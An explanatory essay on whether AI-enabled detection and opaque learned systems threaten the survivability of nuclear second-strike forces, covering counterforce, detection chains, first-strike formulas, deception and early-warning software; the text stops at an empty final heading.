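# AI detection, opaque decision systems and the stability of nuclear deterrence

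## Second-strike forces, counterforce and what learned systems do

Nuclear deterrence is the practice of threatening nuclear retaliation to dissuade an opponent from attacking or from doing something else that a state will not tolerate. Nine states have nuclear weapons. Against an opponent that also has them, the threat works only if enough of a state's weapons would survive an attack to strike back and the opponent believes that they would. Several states meet this condition by hiding part of their forces on submarines at sea or on heavy trucks that move between concealed sites. Programs that find objects in images and other sensor data have improved a great deal since the early 2010s, and strategists disagree about whether hiding will keep working against them.

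### Deterrence, first strikes and stability

A first strike is a nuclear attack meant to destroy the opponent's nuclear forces before the opponent can use them. A second-strike capability is the ability to absorb a first strike and still inflict unacceptable damage in return. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that this ability is the central pillar of deterrence, because striking first at an opponent who has it would be suicidal. When two rivals each have this capability and know that the other does too, strategists call the situation mutual assured destruction. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) argue in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that this shared threat eventually led the United States and the Soviet Union to put less emphasis on pre-emptive attack in their war plans.

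Survivability is the likelihood that a weapon or force remains usable after an attack. Deterrence depends on the number of weapons left after an attack, so a small arsenal can deter better than a large one. For example, a thousand warheads parked at three airfields would be easier to destroy than forty on a submarine that nobody can find.

Lalwani and her co-author Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describe three ways to defeat a second-strike capability. An attacker could destroy the whole arsenal at once. It could disable the opponent's nuclear command and control, meaning the sensors, communications and procedures through which leaders learn of an attack and order nuclear use. Or it could build missile defences good enough to stop whatever the opponent still launches. Better detection bears most directly on the first of these, which submarines and mobile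 missiles are meant to make impossible.

Counterforce means targeting an opponent's nuclear weapons and their command systems rather than its cities. A state might do this to disarm the opponent completely, or only for damage limitation, which means reducing the retaliation it would suffer in a nuclear war. The first aim requires far better detection than the second. An attacker who destroys 95 of 100 single-warhead missiles has greatly limited the damage but still faces five nuclear explosions.

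Acton and Panda (2026) write in *Nuclear Weapons and the Future of American Power* that US war plans include the option of pre-emptive counterforce strikes on an adversary's nuclear forces, command systems and political leadership. One reason is that an American promise to defend an ally such as Estonia with nuclear weapons sounds more believable if Washington thinks it could survive the war that followed. Acton and Panda count only the United States and Russia, among the nine nuclear-armed states, as having pursued counterforce capabilities. Critics reply that no attack on Russia or China could meaningfully reduce the damage to the United States, since both will do whatever keeps enough of their weapons safe. Acton and Panda decline to settle the dispute because nobody has used a nuclear weapon in more than eighty years, so there is almost no direct evidence. The lack of recent nuclear use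 also limits every kind of evidence about detection and deterrence.

Definitions of strategic stability vary in breadth. The Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, defines it narrowly as nuclear-armed states lacking the incentive to conduct a first strike. PIR Center's *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025) adds the absence of incentives to build up a nuclear force. At a Carnegie Endowment discussion in 2013, James Acton defined it as neither state seeing a reason to change or use its forces out of fear that the other might go first in a crisis. Some writers extend the term to the whole political relationship between the states. Here it means that no nuclear-armed state has a strong incentive to strike first or to build up its forces out of fear.

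First-strike stability concerns the incentive to attack first in a crisis, and arms-race stability concerns the incentive to build up forces. Improving one can weaken the other. If a state worries that its 100 missiles could be destroyed and builds 200 more, it becomes harder to disarm, which helps first-strike stability, but its rival now has 200 more targets to plan for. Acton and Panda report that planners generally assign two warheads to each missile silo, so each new silo gives the rival a reason to add two warheads.

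### How states keep their weapons safe

A state can harden its weapons, move them or conceal them, and most forces combine at least two of these. Silos, which are reinforced underground shafts, are the clearest case of hardening. The opponent usually knows where they are, so their protection depends on how many warheads an attacker needs to destroy them and how accurate those warheads must be. Silos are vulnerable to missiles that carry several warheads, each with its own target. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) points out that one such missile can threaten up to ten silos, which puts leaders under pressure to fire before they lose their own missiles. One response is launch on warning, which means firing a retaliatory strike on sensor evidence of an attack, before any warhead has landed.

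Mobile launchers are vehicles that carry, raise and fire ballistic missiles. They depend on both movement and concealment, hiding under netting or bridges or in tunnels and moving in short bursts at night or under cloud. Russia and China use them. The United States does not, and Winter-Levy gives a political reason, which is that Americans would not accept nuclear missiles being driven past their towns. Bombers can also move, but they are exposed on the ground and need warning to get into the air.

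Ballistic-missile submarines carry long-range nuclear missiles and survive by staying hidden. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so hunters depend mostly on sound. By Kristensen and Korda's figures, each American submarine has 20 missiles with four or five warheads each, or 80 to 100 warheads in total. An attacker who missed even one submarine would therefore have failed to disarm the United States.

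Kristensen and Korda, writing for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, estimate that the nine nuclear-armed states had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use, and the rest awaited dismantling. Between 2,100 and 2,200 were on ballistic missiles kept on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. The table gives their estimates by state. "Deployed" warheads are those on missiles or at bases with operational forces.

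| State | Stockpile | Deployed | Missile submarines | Land-based missiles | Nuclear-capable aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 | 13 | 324 intercontinental, silo and mobile | 60 bombers, plus shorter-range aircraft |
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 | 14 | 400, all in silos | 65 bombers, plus fighters |
| China | 620 | 34 | 6 | 775 launchers, silo and mobile | 20 |
| France | 290 | 280 | 4 | none | 50 |
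| United Kingdom | 225 | 120 | 4 | none | none |
| India | 190 | 12 | 3 | 88 launchers | 48 |
| Pakistan | 170 | none | none | 126 launchers | 36 |
| Israel | 90 | none | 5, possibly with cruise missiles | 50 launchers | 50 |
| North Korea | 60 | none | none operational | number uncertain | none listed |

Nuclear-armed states differ widely in how much they depend on hidden forces. Britain relies entirely on submarines and keeps at least one at sea at all times, with about 40 warheads aboard. France has put 240 of its 290 warheads on submarines. China has long relied on mobile missiles and on keeping warheads in storage, and has recently added about 320 silos for one type of missile and begun near-continuous submarine patrols. Pakistan stores its warheads apart from their launchers, so an attacker might strike the storage sites before any launcher had left its base.

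Official data on the two largest arsenals has become scarcer. The 2010 New START treaty capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026). (The table's figures are higher partly because they include weapons stored at bomber bases and American tactical bombs in Europe.) The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Washington had not answered a Russian offer to keep observing its limits informally, according to Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. In July Acton and Panda knew of no breach of the old limits by either side, though they doubted that the restraint would last. The American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen in November and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear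 risks, if Blinova's (2026) report for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, is right. Such a general statement does not replace inspections, which helped each side know how many launchers the other had. An attacker who must find every launcher needs that number first.

### Finding one mobile launcher

The steps in the detection chain are noticing an object, identifying it, locating it, tracking it, striking it and confirming the result. The object might be a launcher that leaves its base at dusk, drives 30 kilometres along a forest road and stops under netting.

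Detecting a mobile missile launcher requires a sensor in the right place at the right moment. Ordinary cameras fail at night and under cloud. Synthetic-aperture radar, which builds images from a moving platform, works in both conditions, but it cannot see into a tunnel, and a satellite passes over any one stretch of road only at intervals. These limits come from orbits and physics, and software helps only once the data has arrived. Winter-Levy thinks the United States probably already collects more from satellites, aircraft and intercepted signals than its analysts can digest. A program can sort through all the images and pass on the few that an analyst should check.

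Identifying the object means telling a launcher from a fuel tanker or a decoy. Software can help by comparing shapes and by fusing data from different sensors, such as a faint radar return and a radio signal from the same spot. The sensor still limits how much detail there is to compare. Locating the object means converting its position in an image into map coordinates, which depends mostly on geometry and on knowing exactly where the sensor was.

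Tracking is harder because the launcher can drive off after the last image. If its top speed is *v* and a weapon arrives a time *t* after that image, the launcher could be anywhere in a circle of area π(*vt*)². At an assumed 40 kilometres an hour, half an hour gives a radius of 20 kilometres and an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. Halving the delay cuts that area to a quarter. Predicting movement can also shrink the area, since such a heavy vehicle keeps to certain roads and bridges, and a program that has learned past patrol habits might rule out most of the circle. Winter-Levy sees the strongest case for AI here. In most unclassified models, the attacker bombards the remaining area with nuclear warheads, so a smaller area means fewer warheads for each launcher.

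The strike itself depends on weapons. A land-based missile takes roughly 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China, and better image analysis does not shorten that flight. Confirming the result requires observing the site again through smoke and dust, with whatever sensors still work.

If any of the six steps fails, the attack on the launcher fails. If each step succeeded 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would succeed about 53 per cent of the time. Raising one step to 99 per cent would lift the total only to about 58 per cent. A large improvement in software therefore matters most where software was the weakest step. Horowitz and colleagues thought in 2019 that software might be the weakest step. In their account, counterforce fails largely because attackers cannot find and track launchers and submarines for long enough to deliver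 a weapon. They added that a disarming strike requires this information in real time. The strike also requires it for every launcher at once, while the defender jams sensors and puts out decoys.

### How a learned detector works

Engineers can write a recognition program by hand as a list of rules, such as flagging any object that is longer than 15 metres and stands on eight axles. Horowitz and colleagues note that militaries have used rule-based systems in nuclear operations for decades, and that such systems do well in predictable settings and often badly in new ones. A learned detector instead recognises targets in sensor data by rules fitted to examples.

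The makers of a launcher-detection program begin with a large set of images in which people have labeled every launcher. The program, usually a neural network, contains many adjustable numbers, called weights, which turn the pixels of an image into a score for whether a launcher is present. A training procedure compares each score with the human label, measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. The scores are useless at first, but after many rounds they mostly match the labels. The makers then test the program on labeled images that they kept out of the training.

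The detector scores each patch of a new image, and the operators choose the score above which a patch raises an alarm. Lowering this threshold means fewer missed launchers but more false alarms. Because launchers are rare, false alarms can far outnumber correct ones even when the error rate is low. If a detector flags 95 per cent of launchers and 1 per cent of everything else, then in a million patches of which 100 contain a launcher, it will raise 95 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones.

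Photographs of launchers for training are not hard to find because states display the vehicles publicly, as China did with one for its new DF-61 missile at a parade in September 2025. But these photographs have little in common with a radar image of netting in a forest. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it encounters in use, and a state that hides its launchers has a strong incentive to create one. The state can also try to feed misleading examples into the training data, or alter what the sensor records so that the network gives a wrong answer with high confidence. Horowitz and colleagues describe both forms of attack. People often cannot tell why a network gave a particular score (opacity). A separate problem is that they often cannot predict how it will behave in conditions they did not test (algorithmic unpredictability).

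Defenders also use learned systems. Kristensen and Korda write that these systems now contribute to many nuclear command and control systems and, given the secrecy, are usually assumed to do mainly support work such as maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring.

### The two claims

One claim is that AI-enabled detection could expose the mobile missiles and submarines that make retaliation certain. The other is that learned systems whose behaviour nobody can fully predict could destroy confidence in those forces even if the forces remain safe. The two claims need different evidence, because a radar study can show whether a satellite would detect a launcher but not what a president would believe about undetected launchers.

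This section starts with the arguments for each claim, followed by calculations of a disarming strike. It then covers studies of satellites and submarine detection, tests of learned detectors, and the record of wars in which one side hunted missile launchers or attacked strategic forces. Next are experiments with decision-makers and language models, which bear mainly on confidence. The section ends with the conduct of nuclear-armed states and expert assessments of more advanced AI.

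## The argument that better detection weakens deterrence

The worry that AI will expose hidden nuclear forces depends on a deductive argument with four premises:

1. A state's ability to retaliate depends on concealing some of its weapons.
2. AI makes concealed weapons easier to find.
3. A rival that can find them has more reason to attack.
4. A state that fears such an attack has reason to act early, either by firing first or by getting ready to fire at very short notice.

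If all four claims are true, better detection makes nuclear war more likely. But each is true only to some degree, and most of the disagreement is about how much. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, warns that nobody yet has the evidence to settle this disagreement, because states have only begun to use machine learning in nuclear operations.

### How far states depend on concealment

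Britain depends completely on concealment because all its nuclear weapons are on submarines. The United States is less dependent on it. Even if an attacker located all 14 American missile submarines, it would still have to destroy 400 silos, which would take 800 warheads at the usual two per silo. China has two hidden forces, submarines and mobile land-based missiles, and an attacker would have to find both. The submarines must pass through narrow straits before their missiles can reach the whole of the United States, but Horowitz and colleagues point out that the mobile missiles can already do so from land.

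Keeping missiles in silos is a poor substitute for hiding them, because a state that relied on silos might have to launch on warning, with only minutes to decide whether the warning was real. It could still threaten retaliation, but there would be a much greater risk of launching by mistake.

### How much easier AI makes the search

Rose Gottemoeller, a former deputy secretary general of NATO, wrote in 2021 that sensors everywhere, combined with large-scale data analysis, were making it possible to detect retaliatory forces reliably. Lin (2025), in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, quotes her alongside the scholar James Johnson, who expects AI to make the hunt for mobile launchers faster and cheaper. Horowitz describes how drones could watch launchers continuously while programs combined their images with other intelligence almost in real time. At sea, sensors placed in advance between Greenland,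 Iceland and Britain could give warning when a submarine passed.

Horowitz and his co-authors considered these possibilities in 2019 and doubted that they would make a disarming strike workable. Their main objection was that the attacker would have to disable or destroy every launcher at about the same time. They also thought that optimistic estimates of counterforce strikes assumed a surprise attack in peacetime, with every sensor working and no interference. A nuclear war would more likely grow out of a conventional one, in which the defender had already dispersed its launchers and begun jamming or destroying sensors.

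They were even more doubtful about submarines. Cheap underwater drones are small, so they carry short-range sensors and small batteries, and an attacker would need enormous numbers of them to cover even part of an ocean. Messages travel slowly and over short distances underwater, so a drone would need a surface relay to report a contact quickly, and the defender could jam that relay. Even after a confirmed contact, a ship or aircraft with a weapon might need hours to arrive. Better software does little to solve these problems.

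Rafael Loss and Joseph Johnson had a similar exchange with Kallenborn the same year. Loss and Johnson argued that too few images of missile launchers existed to train a reliable detector. In *AI Risks to Nuclear Deterrence Are Real*, Kallenborn (2019) accepted much of their technical case but thought that they were judging AI in isolation. Human analysts can check what a program flags, and spies or drones can narrow the search. If someone sees a submarine leave its base, for example, the area of ocean to search shrinks drastically. Kallenborn also argued that an attacker does not need to know where everything is all the time, because it can wait for a moment when it does.

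How often an attacker could locate every launcher at once depends heavily on the size of the force. Suppose the attacker knows each launcher's location 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others. It would know where all of a force of ten were about 35 per cent of the time, but all of a force of a hundred only about once in 38,000 checks. If it knew each location only half the time, it would locate all ten just 0.1 per cent of the time. In practice the chances are not independent, because many launchers may sit in their garrisons during a quiet week. This would make it more common for all of them to be located at once, but mostly in peacetime, when a state has least reason to attack. Kallenborn concedes this and adds that the attacker would also need enough weapons within range.

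### When an attack looks worthwhile

The premise that a vulnerable force invites attack can be put as a formula. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, derives one for a state that is deciding whether to strike first. Let *V* be the gain from disarming the rival, *D* the damage from retaliation, *I* the cost of attacking and *p* the chance of complete success. The attacker gains *V* with probability *p*, suffers *D* with probability 1 − *p*, and pays *I* either way. If waiting is worth zero, attacking is better than waiting when *pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I* is greater than zero. The attacker's threshold, meaning the smallest gain that would justify the attack, is therefore:

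*V* = (*I* + (1 − *p*)*D*) / *p*

Take *D* = 100 and *I* = 1. At *p* = 0.5 the gain would have to be 102, which is more than the damage from retaliation. The required gain falls to about 12 at *p* = 0.9 and about 2 at *p* = 0.99. This is the strongest support for the argument, because a state with modest ambitions might find an attack worthwhile if it trusted its sensors enough.

But *p* is the chance of destroying the whole force, which is much lower than the chance of destroying any one weapon. If an attacker has an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, the chance of destroying them all is only about 37 per cent. The threshold is then about 176. To reach *p* = 0.9, the attacker would need about a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each launcher.

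The formula also allows only two outcomes, complete success and full retaliation, although an attacker might destroy 95 missiles out of 100 and suffer far less than *D*. This makes attacking look worse than it may be for a state that wants only to limit damage. Other omissions make attacking look better than it may be. Tan assumes that leaders are risk-neutral, so that a 1 per cent chance of losing 100 cities counts the same as the certain loss of one. Most leaders would probably be far more cautious. Horowitz and colleagues think that even a low probability of one surviving weapon could be enough to deter, since one weapon can destroy a city. Leaders would also have to estimate *p* without ever having tried such an attack. And *V* might not be large, because a state that killed millions of people to disarm a rival would still have to deal with the fallout, its own allies and the other nuclear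 powers.

The assumption that waiting is worth zero matters most for what follows. Tan's main subject is a race to build artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that could do all human intellectual work. In that model, a disaster harms both competitors whichever of them causes it, so *D* appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. A bigger potential disaster therefore does not slow the race. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that waits survives. But a leader who expects the rival to attack anyway would not see waiting as safe, and the nuclear case would then begin to resemble Tan's race.

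### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Thomas Schelling, an American economist, described this problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other thinks that he is. Schelling applied this to nuclear-armed states. Each might have a temptation to strike first that is too small to cause a war by itself but grows as each side takes account of the other's temptation.

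Adding the risk of waiting to Tan's threshold shows why detection matters here. Let *r* be the chance that the rival will strike first if one waits, and *L* the damage its strike would do. Waiting then has an expected loss of *rL*, and the threshold becomes (*I* + (1 − *p*)*D* − *rL*) / *p*. With *L* = 100 and the other values as before, the last column of the table gives the value of *r* above which attacking looks better than waiting even if the attack would gain nothing.

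| Chance of complete success (*p*) | Gain needed if waiting is safe (*V*) | Fear at which no gain is needed (*r*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 102 | 51% |
| 0.9 | about 12 | 11% |
| 0.99 | about 2 | 2% |

Suppose that the United States and Russia can each disarm the other with *p* = 0.9, and each sees a 5 per cent chance of being attacked. The United States then moves its bombers to safer airfields. In Kallenborn's example, a Russian official sees American bombers deploy and wonders whether Washington fears a strike or is preparing one. If the official's estimate rises to 8 per cent and Russia alerts its own forces, the American estimate may rise to 12 per cent, at which point attacking looks better than waiting. At *p* = 0.5, the same misunderstanding would leave both sides far below the 51 per cent at which attacking would look better.

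Schelling concluded that the balance is stable only when a first strike by either side would leave the other able to strike back. A state is therefore safer when its rival's weapons are safe, because a rival that does not fear for its weapons has less reason to strike first.

This spiral needs two states that would each benefit from going first, and many nuclear rivalries don't have that. North Korea has no prospect of disarming the United States, so *p* is close to zero, and under the formula it has no reason to strike first to avoid retaliation, however frightened it is. It might still fire some weapons early to stop an invasion, or for fear of losing them. Horowitz and colleagues list other ways a weaker state can act early, including raising alert levels, giving field commanders authority to launch, and automating more of the launch process. They expect the states that feel least secure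 to accept the most risk from automation. These measures might protect the force, but they also increase the chance of an unintended launch.

Even between equals, fear may not lead to attack. The political scientist Dan Reiter argued in 1995 that pre-emptive wars almost never happen. Horowitz adds that leaders dislike limiting their own options and that militaries want full control of their most destructive weapons. Better detection could even reduce the fear. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that if each side can see that the other's bombers are still on the ground, leaders may be less likely to mistake an exercise for an attack, and less tempted to try a surprise attack that the other side would notice. The same satellites can therefore raise *p* and lower *r*, and which effect is larger depends on what they detect. Seeing a rival's airfields mostly reassures both sides, but continuous tracking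 of every mobile launcher would alarm the state that owns them.

### Whether states can escape mutual vulnerability

Some strategists think no attacker will ever get *p* high enough against a major power. Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, argued in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989) that no policy can end the mutual vulnerability of states with large nuclear arsenals, so having more or better weapons than a rival brings little advantage. Charles Glaser and Steve Fetter reached a similar conclusion about China in 2016. They advised the United States to give up trying to limit the damage China could do, because China could restore its ability to retaliate and the attempt would make a crisis more dangerous.

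The other school holds that counterforce and nuclear superiority still matter. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press use attack calculations to argue that more accurate weapons and better sensors have made nuclear forces much easier to destroy. Matthew Kroenig argues that a state with a larger arsenal expects to suffer less in a nuclear war and can therefore run greater risks in a crisis. American policy leans toward this school. According to Acton and Panda, it rests partly on the premise that a nuclear war can be won, although American officials have also repeated Ronald Reagan's statement that nobody can win one.

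Part of this dispute is about whether to judge an attack by the losses it prevents or the losses that remain. If an attack would reduce retaliation from 100 explosions to five, Kroenig's side emphasizes that it would save tens of millions of lives and may make a president readier to defend an ally, while Jervis's side objects that five cities would still be destroyed, which is more than any likely political aim is worth. Better sensors might change the number of surviving weapons, but they cannot determine how many losses are acceptable.

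The rest of the disagreement is about cost, which evidence could help settle. Acton and Panda note that the United States has needed several interceptors to be sure of stopping one warhead, so a rival can add warheads much more cheaply than Washington can add defences. Jervis's side expects the same with detection, because a state that fears for 100 launchers can build more or dig more tunnels. This is less clear for software. Training a good detector is expensive, but running another copy is cheap, and each new launcher may add little to the attacker's cost of searching, though it still increases the number of weapons the attacker needs.

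### Deception and the contest between hiding and finding

Most versions of the argument treat AI as a tool for the side that searches. Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, thinks it may help the side that hides even more. According to the catalogue summary of his *Deterrence under uncertainty* (2023), AI could greatly affect strategic stability even if retaliatory forces stay safe. Lin's review of the book gives two reasons why more data will not make a battlefield transparent.

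Some of the data will be wrong because of faulty sensors or enemy deception. To decide which reports to ignore, an analyst or a program needs a theory of which sources are reliable, and more data of the same doubtful quality cannot provide one.

The other reason, from theoretical computer science, is that as data accumulate, the work of fitting them into one consistent picture can grow faster than any realistic increase in computing power. Suppose three radar images of a region each show the same 20 trucks as dots, and a program must work out which dots show the same truck. There are about 6 × 10³⁶ ways to join the dots into 20 tracks. Good programs do not try them all, but for three or more images, no known method is both fast and exact in every case.

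Lin himself describes two ways around this difficulty. The mathematical result concerns the worst case, and real searches may be easier because heavy launchers keep to certain roads. A program can also look for an approximate answer, which usually takes far less computing. These replies are convincing for an attacker who only wants to limit damage and can accept missing a few launchers, but much less so for one who must find them all, because an approximate answer may miss a launcher that then fires back. The defender will also try to make the attacker's problem as hard as possible.

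Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, describe how AI could help a state hide its forces from an adversary. They start with a technique in which one neural network produces fake images while another tries to tell them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. Engineers could adapt this to imitate the radar or radio signature of a missile launcher. They could also generate images that look plausible but contain nothing a person or program can identify, then recreate the effect on the ground with decoys, false radio traffic and carefully placed real equipment. Geist and Blumenthal call an automated planner of such deception a "fog of war machine". The adversary needs examples of real signals to catch the fakes, and the hiding state can deny it clean examples by mixing false details into those signals. Opinio Juris' *Symposium on International Law and Artificial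 Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2026) reports that developers are now rapidly applying generative AI to dummy radar, sound and heat signatures.

Another advantage for the hider, which Lin emphasises, is that a state can practise detection against its own launchers and submarines as often as it likes, and it knows their weaknesses better than any rival does. Lin finds it absurd to think that a nuclear-armed state would watch its forces become vulnerable and do nothing. When radar exposed bombers, air forces responded with jamming, strips of reflective foil and low flight. When missile defences threatened missiles, designers put several warheads on each missile. The multiple warheads worked, but they also allowed a single missile to threaten several silos, so a measure that protects one state's forces can create a new danger for its rival.

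The record of past predictions also supports Geist. In 1996 General Ronald Fogleman, then head of the US Air Force, said that in the first quarter of the new century it would become possible to find and target anything that moves on the surface of the earth. That period is over, and no state is known to have this ability. It could still become possible, because decoys cost money, they must fool radar, cameras and radio receivers at once, and the hider may not know about all of the finder's sensors. A large country with many roads and a big defence budget can hide much more easily than North Korea can.

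Deterrence may not be safe even if hiding wins. In 2019, Geist and Blumenthal expected a "more jittery world" in which neither side could measure the balance between attack and defence, and efforts to build trust would suffer because each side might suspect the other of staging what it showed. A defender also cannot easily check whether its decoys work, since a rival that has seen through them has good reason to hide the fact. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* presents a more reassuring view, summarising Geist's position as roughly that deterrence is safe if hiding wins.

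Good deception lowers *p*, the attacker's chance of success. If *p* falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the threshold gain for an attack rises from 12 to 102, and it would take far more fear to push the attacker into striking first. So deception should help deterrence on balance, even if it makes both sides more nervous. The exception is an attacker that does not know it has been fooled. If its programs have classified every decoy as a launcher with high confidence and missed several real launchers, it may believe *p* is 0.99 and attack a force that can still retaliate. A state that relies on decoys therefore has an interest in letting its rivals know it has them.

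## The argument that opaque systems undermine confidence

An attacker that trusts its software too much may mistake decoys for launchers and start a nuclear war. A defender may put its forces on dangerously high alert because it fears an adversary's software that does not work. Learned systems could therefore weaken deterrence by changing what leaders believe about missiles and submarines, even when those forces are as safe as before. People who make this argument often call the systems opaque, or black boxes, but opacity is only one of four properties that could have this effect.

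### Opacity, unpredictability, unreliability and secrecy

An opaque detector might give a patch of Siberian forest a score of 0.97. The analyst cannot tell whether it responded to the outline of a launcher under netting or to a type of clearing that happened to appear in many of the training images.

A detection system is unpredictable if it found every launcher in summer trials but nobody can say how many it would find in snow under a new kind of netting.

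An unreliable system fails often. A detector that misses 30 of every 100 launchers in dense forest is unreliable, but its makers may know exactly why it misses them and predict the rate quite well.

The remaining property is that a rival cannot inspect the software. Even if the United States understood its own detector perfectly, Russia would still not know what the detector could find. This uncertainty comes from secrecy, and would also exist if engineers had written the program by hand.

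*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates how equally reliable systems can differ in how predictable their failures are. It compares six hypothetical self-driving systems with the same average performance, 62.5 per cent. One does badly on winding roads and another in fog, so a passenger could tell which trips to avoid, but the failures of two others follow no simple pattern. Similarly, a war planner could work around a detector that fails only in snow by attacking in summer, but not around one that fails equally often in places nobody can identify. The paper also argues that anticipating a failure matters more than explaining it afterwards. This applies to an attacker too, since finding out after the war why its detector missed ten launchers would be too late to change the decision to strike.

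Writers on military AI do not use these words consistently. Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, treats predictability and understandability as separate properties. The study's publisher, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, acknowledged in *Mystery Machines* (2020) that the meaning of both was still unclear. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on military AI, groups explainability, predictability and reliability under transparency. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) makes predictability a part of reliability, alongside consistency, robustness and safety. The distinctions matter because different problems need different remedies. Explaining each score better would not solve problems caused by snow, and a rival who never sees the test results would learn nothing from thousands of extra tests.

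### What an attacker cannot test

The attacker's main difficulty is unpredictability, because it has never seen how the missiles it needs to find would disperse in a war. Wu (2013), in *Certainty of Uncertainty*, pieced together from Chinese media reports how China's mobile missiles would operate. In peacetime they stay in underground facilities. If China saw signs that another state was preparing a nuclear attack, crews would disperse them to concealed sites, and on a launch order they would drive to pre-surveyed launch sites. A launch unit for one missile, the DF-21, consisted of six trucks. When crews learned that a satellite was about to pass, they would stop and put up camouflage. Some of this may have changed since 2013, but foreign satellite images still show mostly tunnel entrances and exercises, and there has never been a full wartime dispersal to observe.

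Testing can establish an upper limit on a detector's wartime error rate only if the test images resemble the wartime ones. If a detector makes no mistakes in *n* independent tests, a statistician can say with 95 per cent confidence that its error rate is below about 3/*n*. Demonstrating the 99.9 per cent success rate that an attacker would need against 100 launchers would therefore take about 3,000 tests in a row without a miss. The attacker could build replica launchers and photograph them that many times, but neither those images nor photographs of the rival's exercises would show how often the detector fails against netting that the rival has kept in a warehouse.

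A high average score does not solve this problem. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) points out that the results of AI agent evaluations can depend on which tasks the evaluators chose. An attacker has to choose its test images without knowing what the defender will do, and the defender can then choose its camouflage based on a guess about what was tested.

An attacker can still learn from exercises, intercepted messages and spies. Wu himself warns against concluding from the failed hunt for Iraqi missiles in 1991 that China's missiles are safe, because American intelligence watches China's nuclear forces much more closely in peacetime than it watched Iraq's missiles. No one could test human photo analysts on a wartime dispersal either. But networks add a new risk because they can give a high score to something unlike anything in their training data, whereas a human analyst might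 notice that the scene was unfamiliar.

### What a defender cannot see

A defender can watch its rival build most weapons. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that construction of the first submarine of the new American class formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. A software update, however, can make an existing satellite much more useful in an afternoon without changing how it looks. The defender can count satellites, work out when they pass overhead and estimate how sharp their images are, but it cannot see what happens to the images on the ground. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, a former senior arms control official on the US National Security Council, called the way each country is integrating AI into its military "a well-kept secret."

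A state in this position may assume the worst. Wu thinks China's adversaries probably assumed that deployed Chinese missiles were ready to fire, because it was hard to find out whether they were. That assumption helped China by making its force look stronger, whereas a defender that assumes its rival's detector works will see its own force as weaker. Horowitz and colleagues think automation is more likely to "be seen to enable" better counterforce than to actually enable it.

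The two sides also need different amounts of certainty. Wu cites a rule of thumb from Denis Healey, a former British defence secretary, that a 5 per cent chance of American retaliation would deter the Russians but that reassuring the Europeans took 95 per cent. Something similar may hold for a state's confidence in its own forces. If China's leaders think their chance of retaliating has fallen from 95 to 50 per cent, they will probably feel much less secure, even though the United States may be as unwilling to attack as ever.

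For submarines, time is also a concern. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* warns that AI could find weaknesses in strategic forces faster than a state can modify them, and that credible modifications may not always exist. The problem is less severe for mobile launchers, since a state can change netting, routes and radio procedures in weeks. But it would have to make these changes without knowing whether they were necessary or had worked.

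### Errors in a state's own warning systems

States also have reason to use learned systems to watch for incoming missiles. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes software that the American company Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether the object is likely to be a missile. Other programs could compare the heat from a suspected launch with records of earlier launches, or detect a faulty sensor. Technical faults have caused several false alarms, including the Soviet one of 1983, so these tools could make nuclear war less likely. Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear arms control at the State Department, told ChinaTalk that AI would be hugely beneficial to early warning and that the decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with the president. *Out of the Loop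 Again* (2025) lists more accurate warning among the arguments for automation, along with the shorter response time that new weapons such as hypersonic missiles allow.

No state has ever recorded a large nuclear attack, so the software has to learn from test flights, space launches and simulations. The event that matters most is therefore the least like its training data, and a filter that discards false tracks may also discard a real one.

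Detecting a launch is also easier than judging what it means. Agahi notes that this judgement depends on the political and military situation, which a program may not consider, and that the program's assessments could leave out important uncertainties. Suppose a program summarises intelligence for a president and says that a rival is dispersing its launchers to prepare for an attack. If the summary omits that all the evidence of dispersal came from one doubtful source, the president might treat a guess as a fact. Horowitz and colleagues add that badly designed automation can make warning systems harder for their users to understand, and that operators may give up their own judgement in a crisis. Experimenters have tested this tendency.

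Opacity does more harm in assessing an alarm than in planning an attack. A planner may have months to test a detector and can manage without knowing the reason for each score. An officer with a few minutes to assess one alarm would benefit greatly from knowing whether the program had reacted to a rocket plume or to a reflection. It is unclear how soon this will matter. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that the Pentagon is concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence and office work, and that nuclear operations are "clearly taking a back seat."

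### Whether an attacker's doubt keeps the peace

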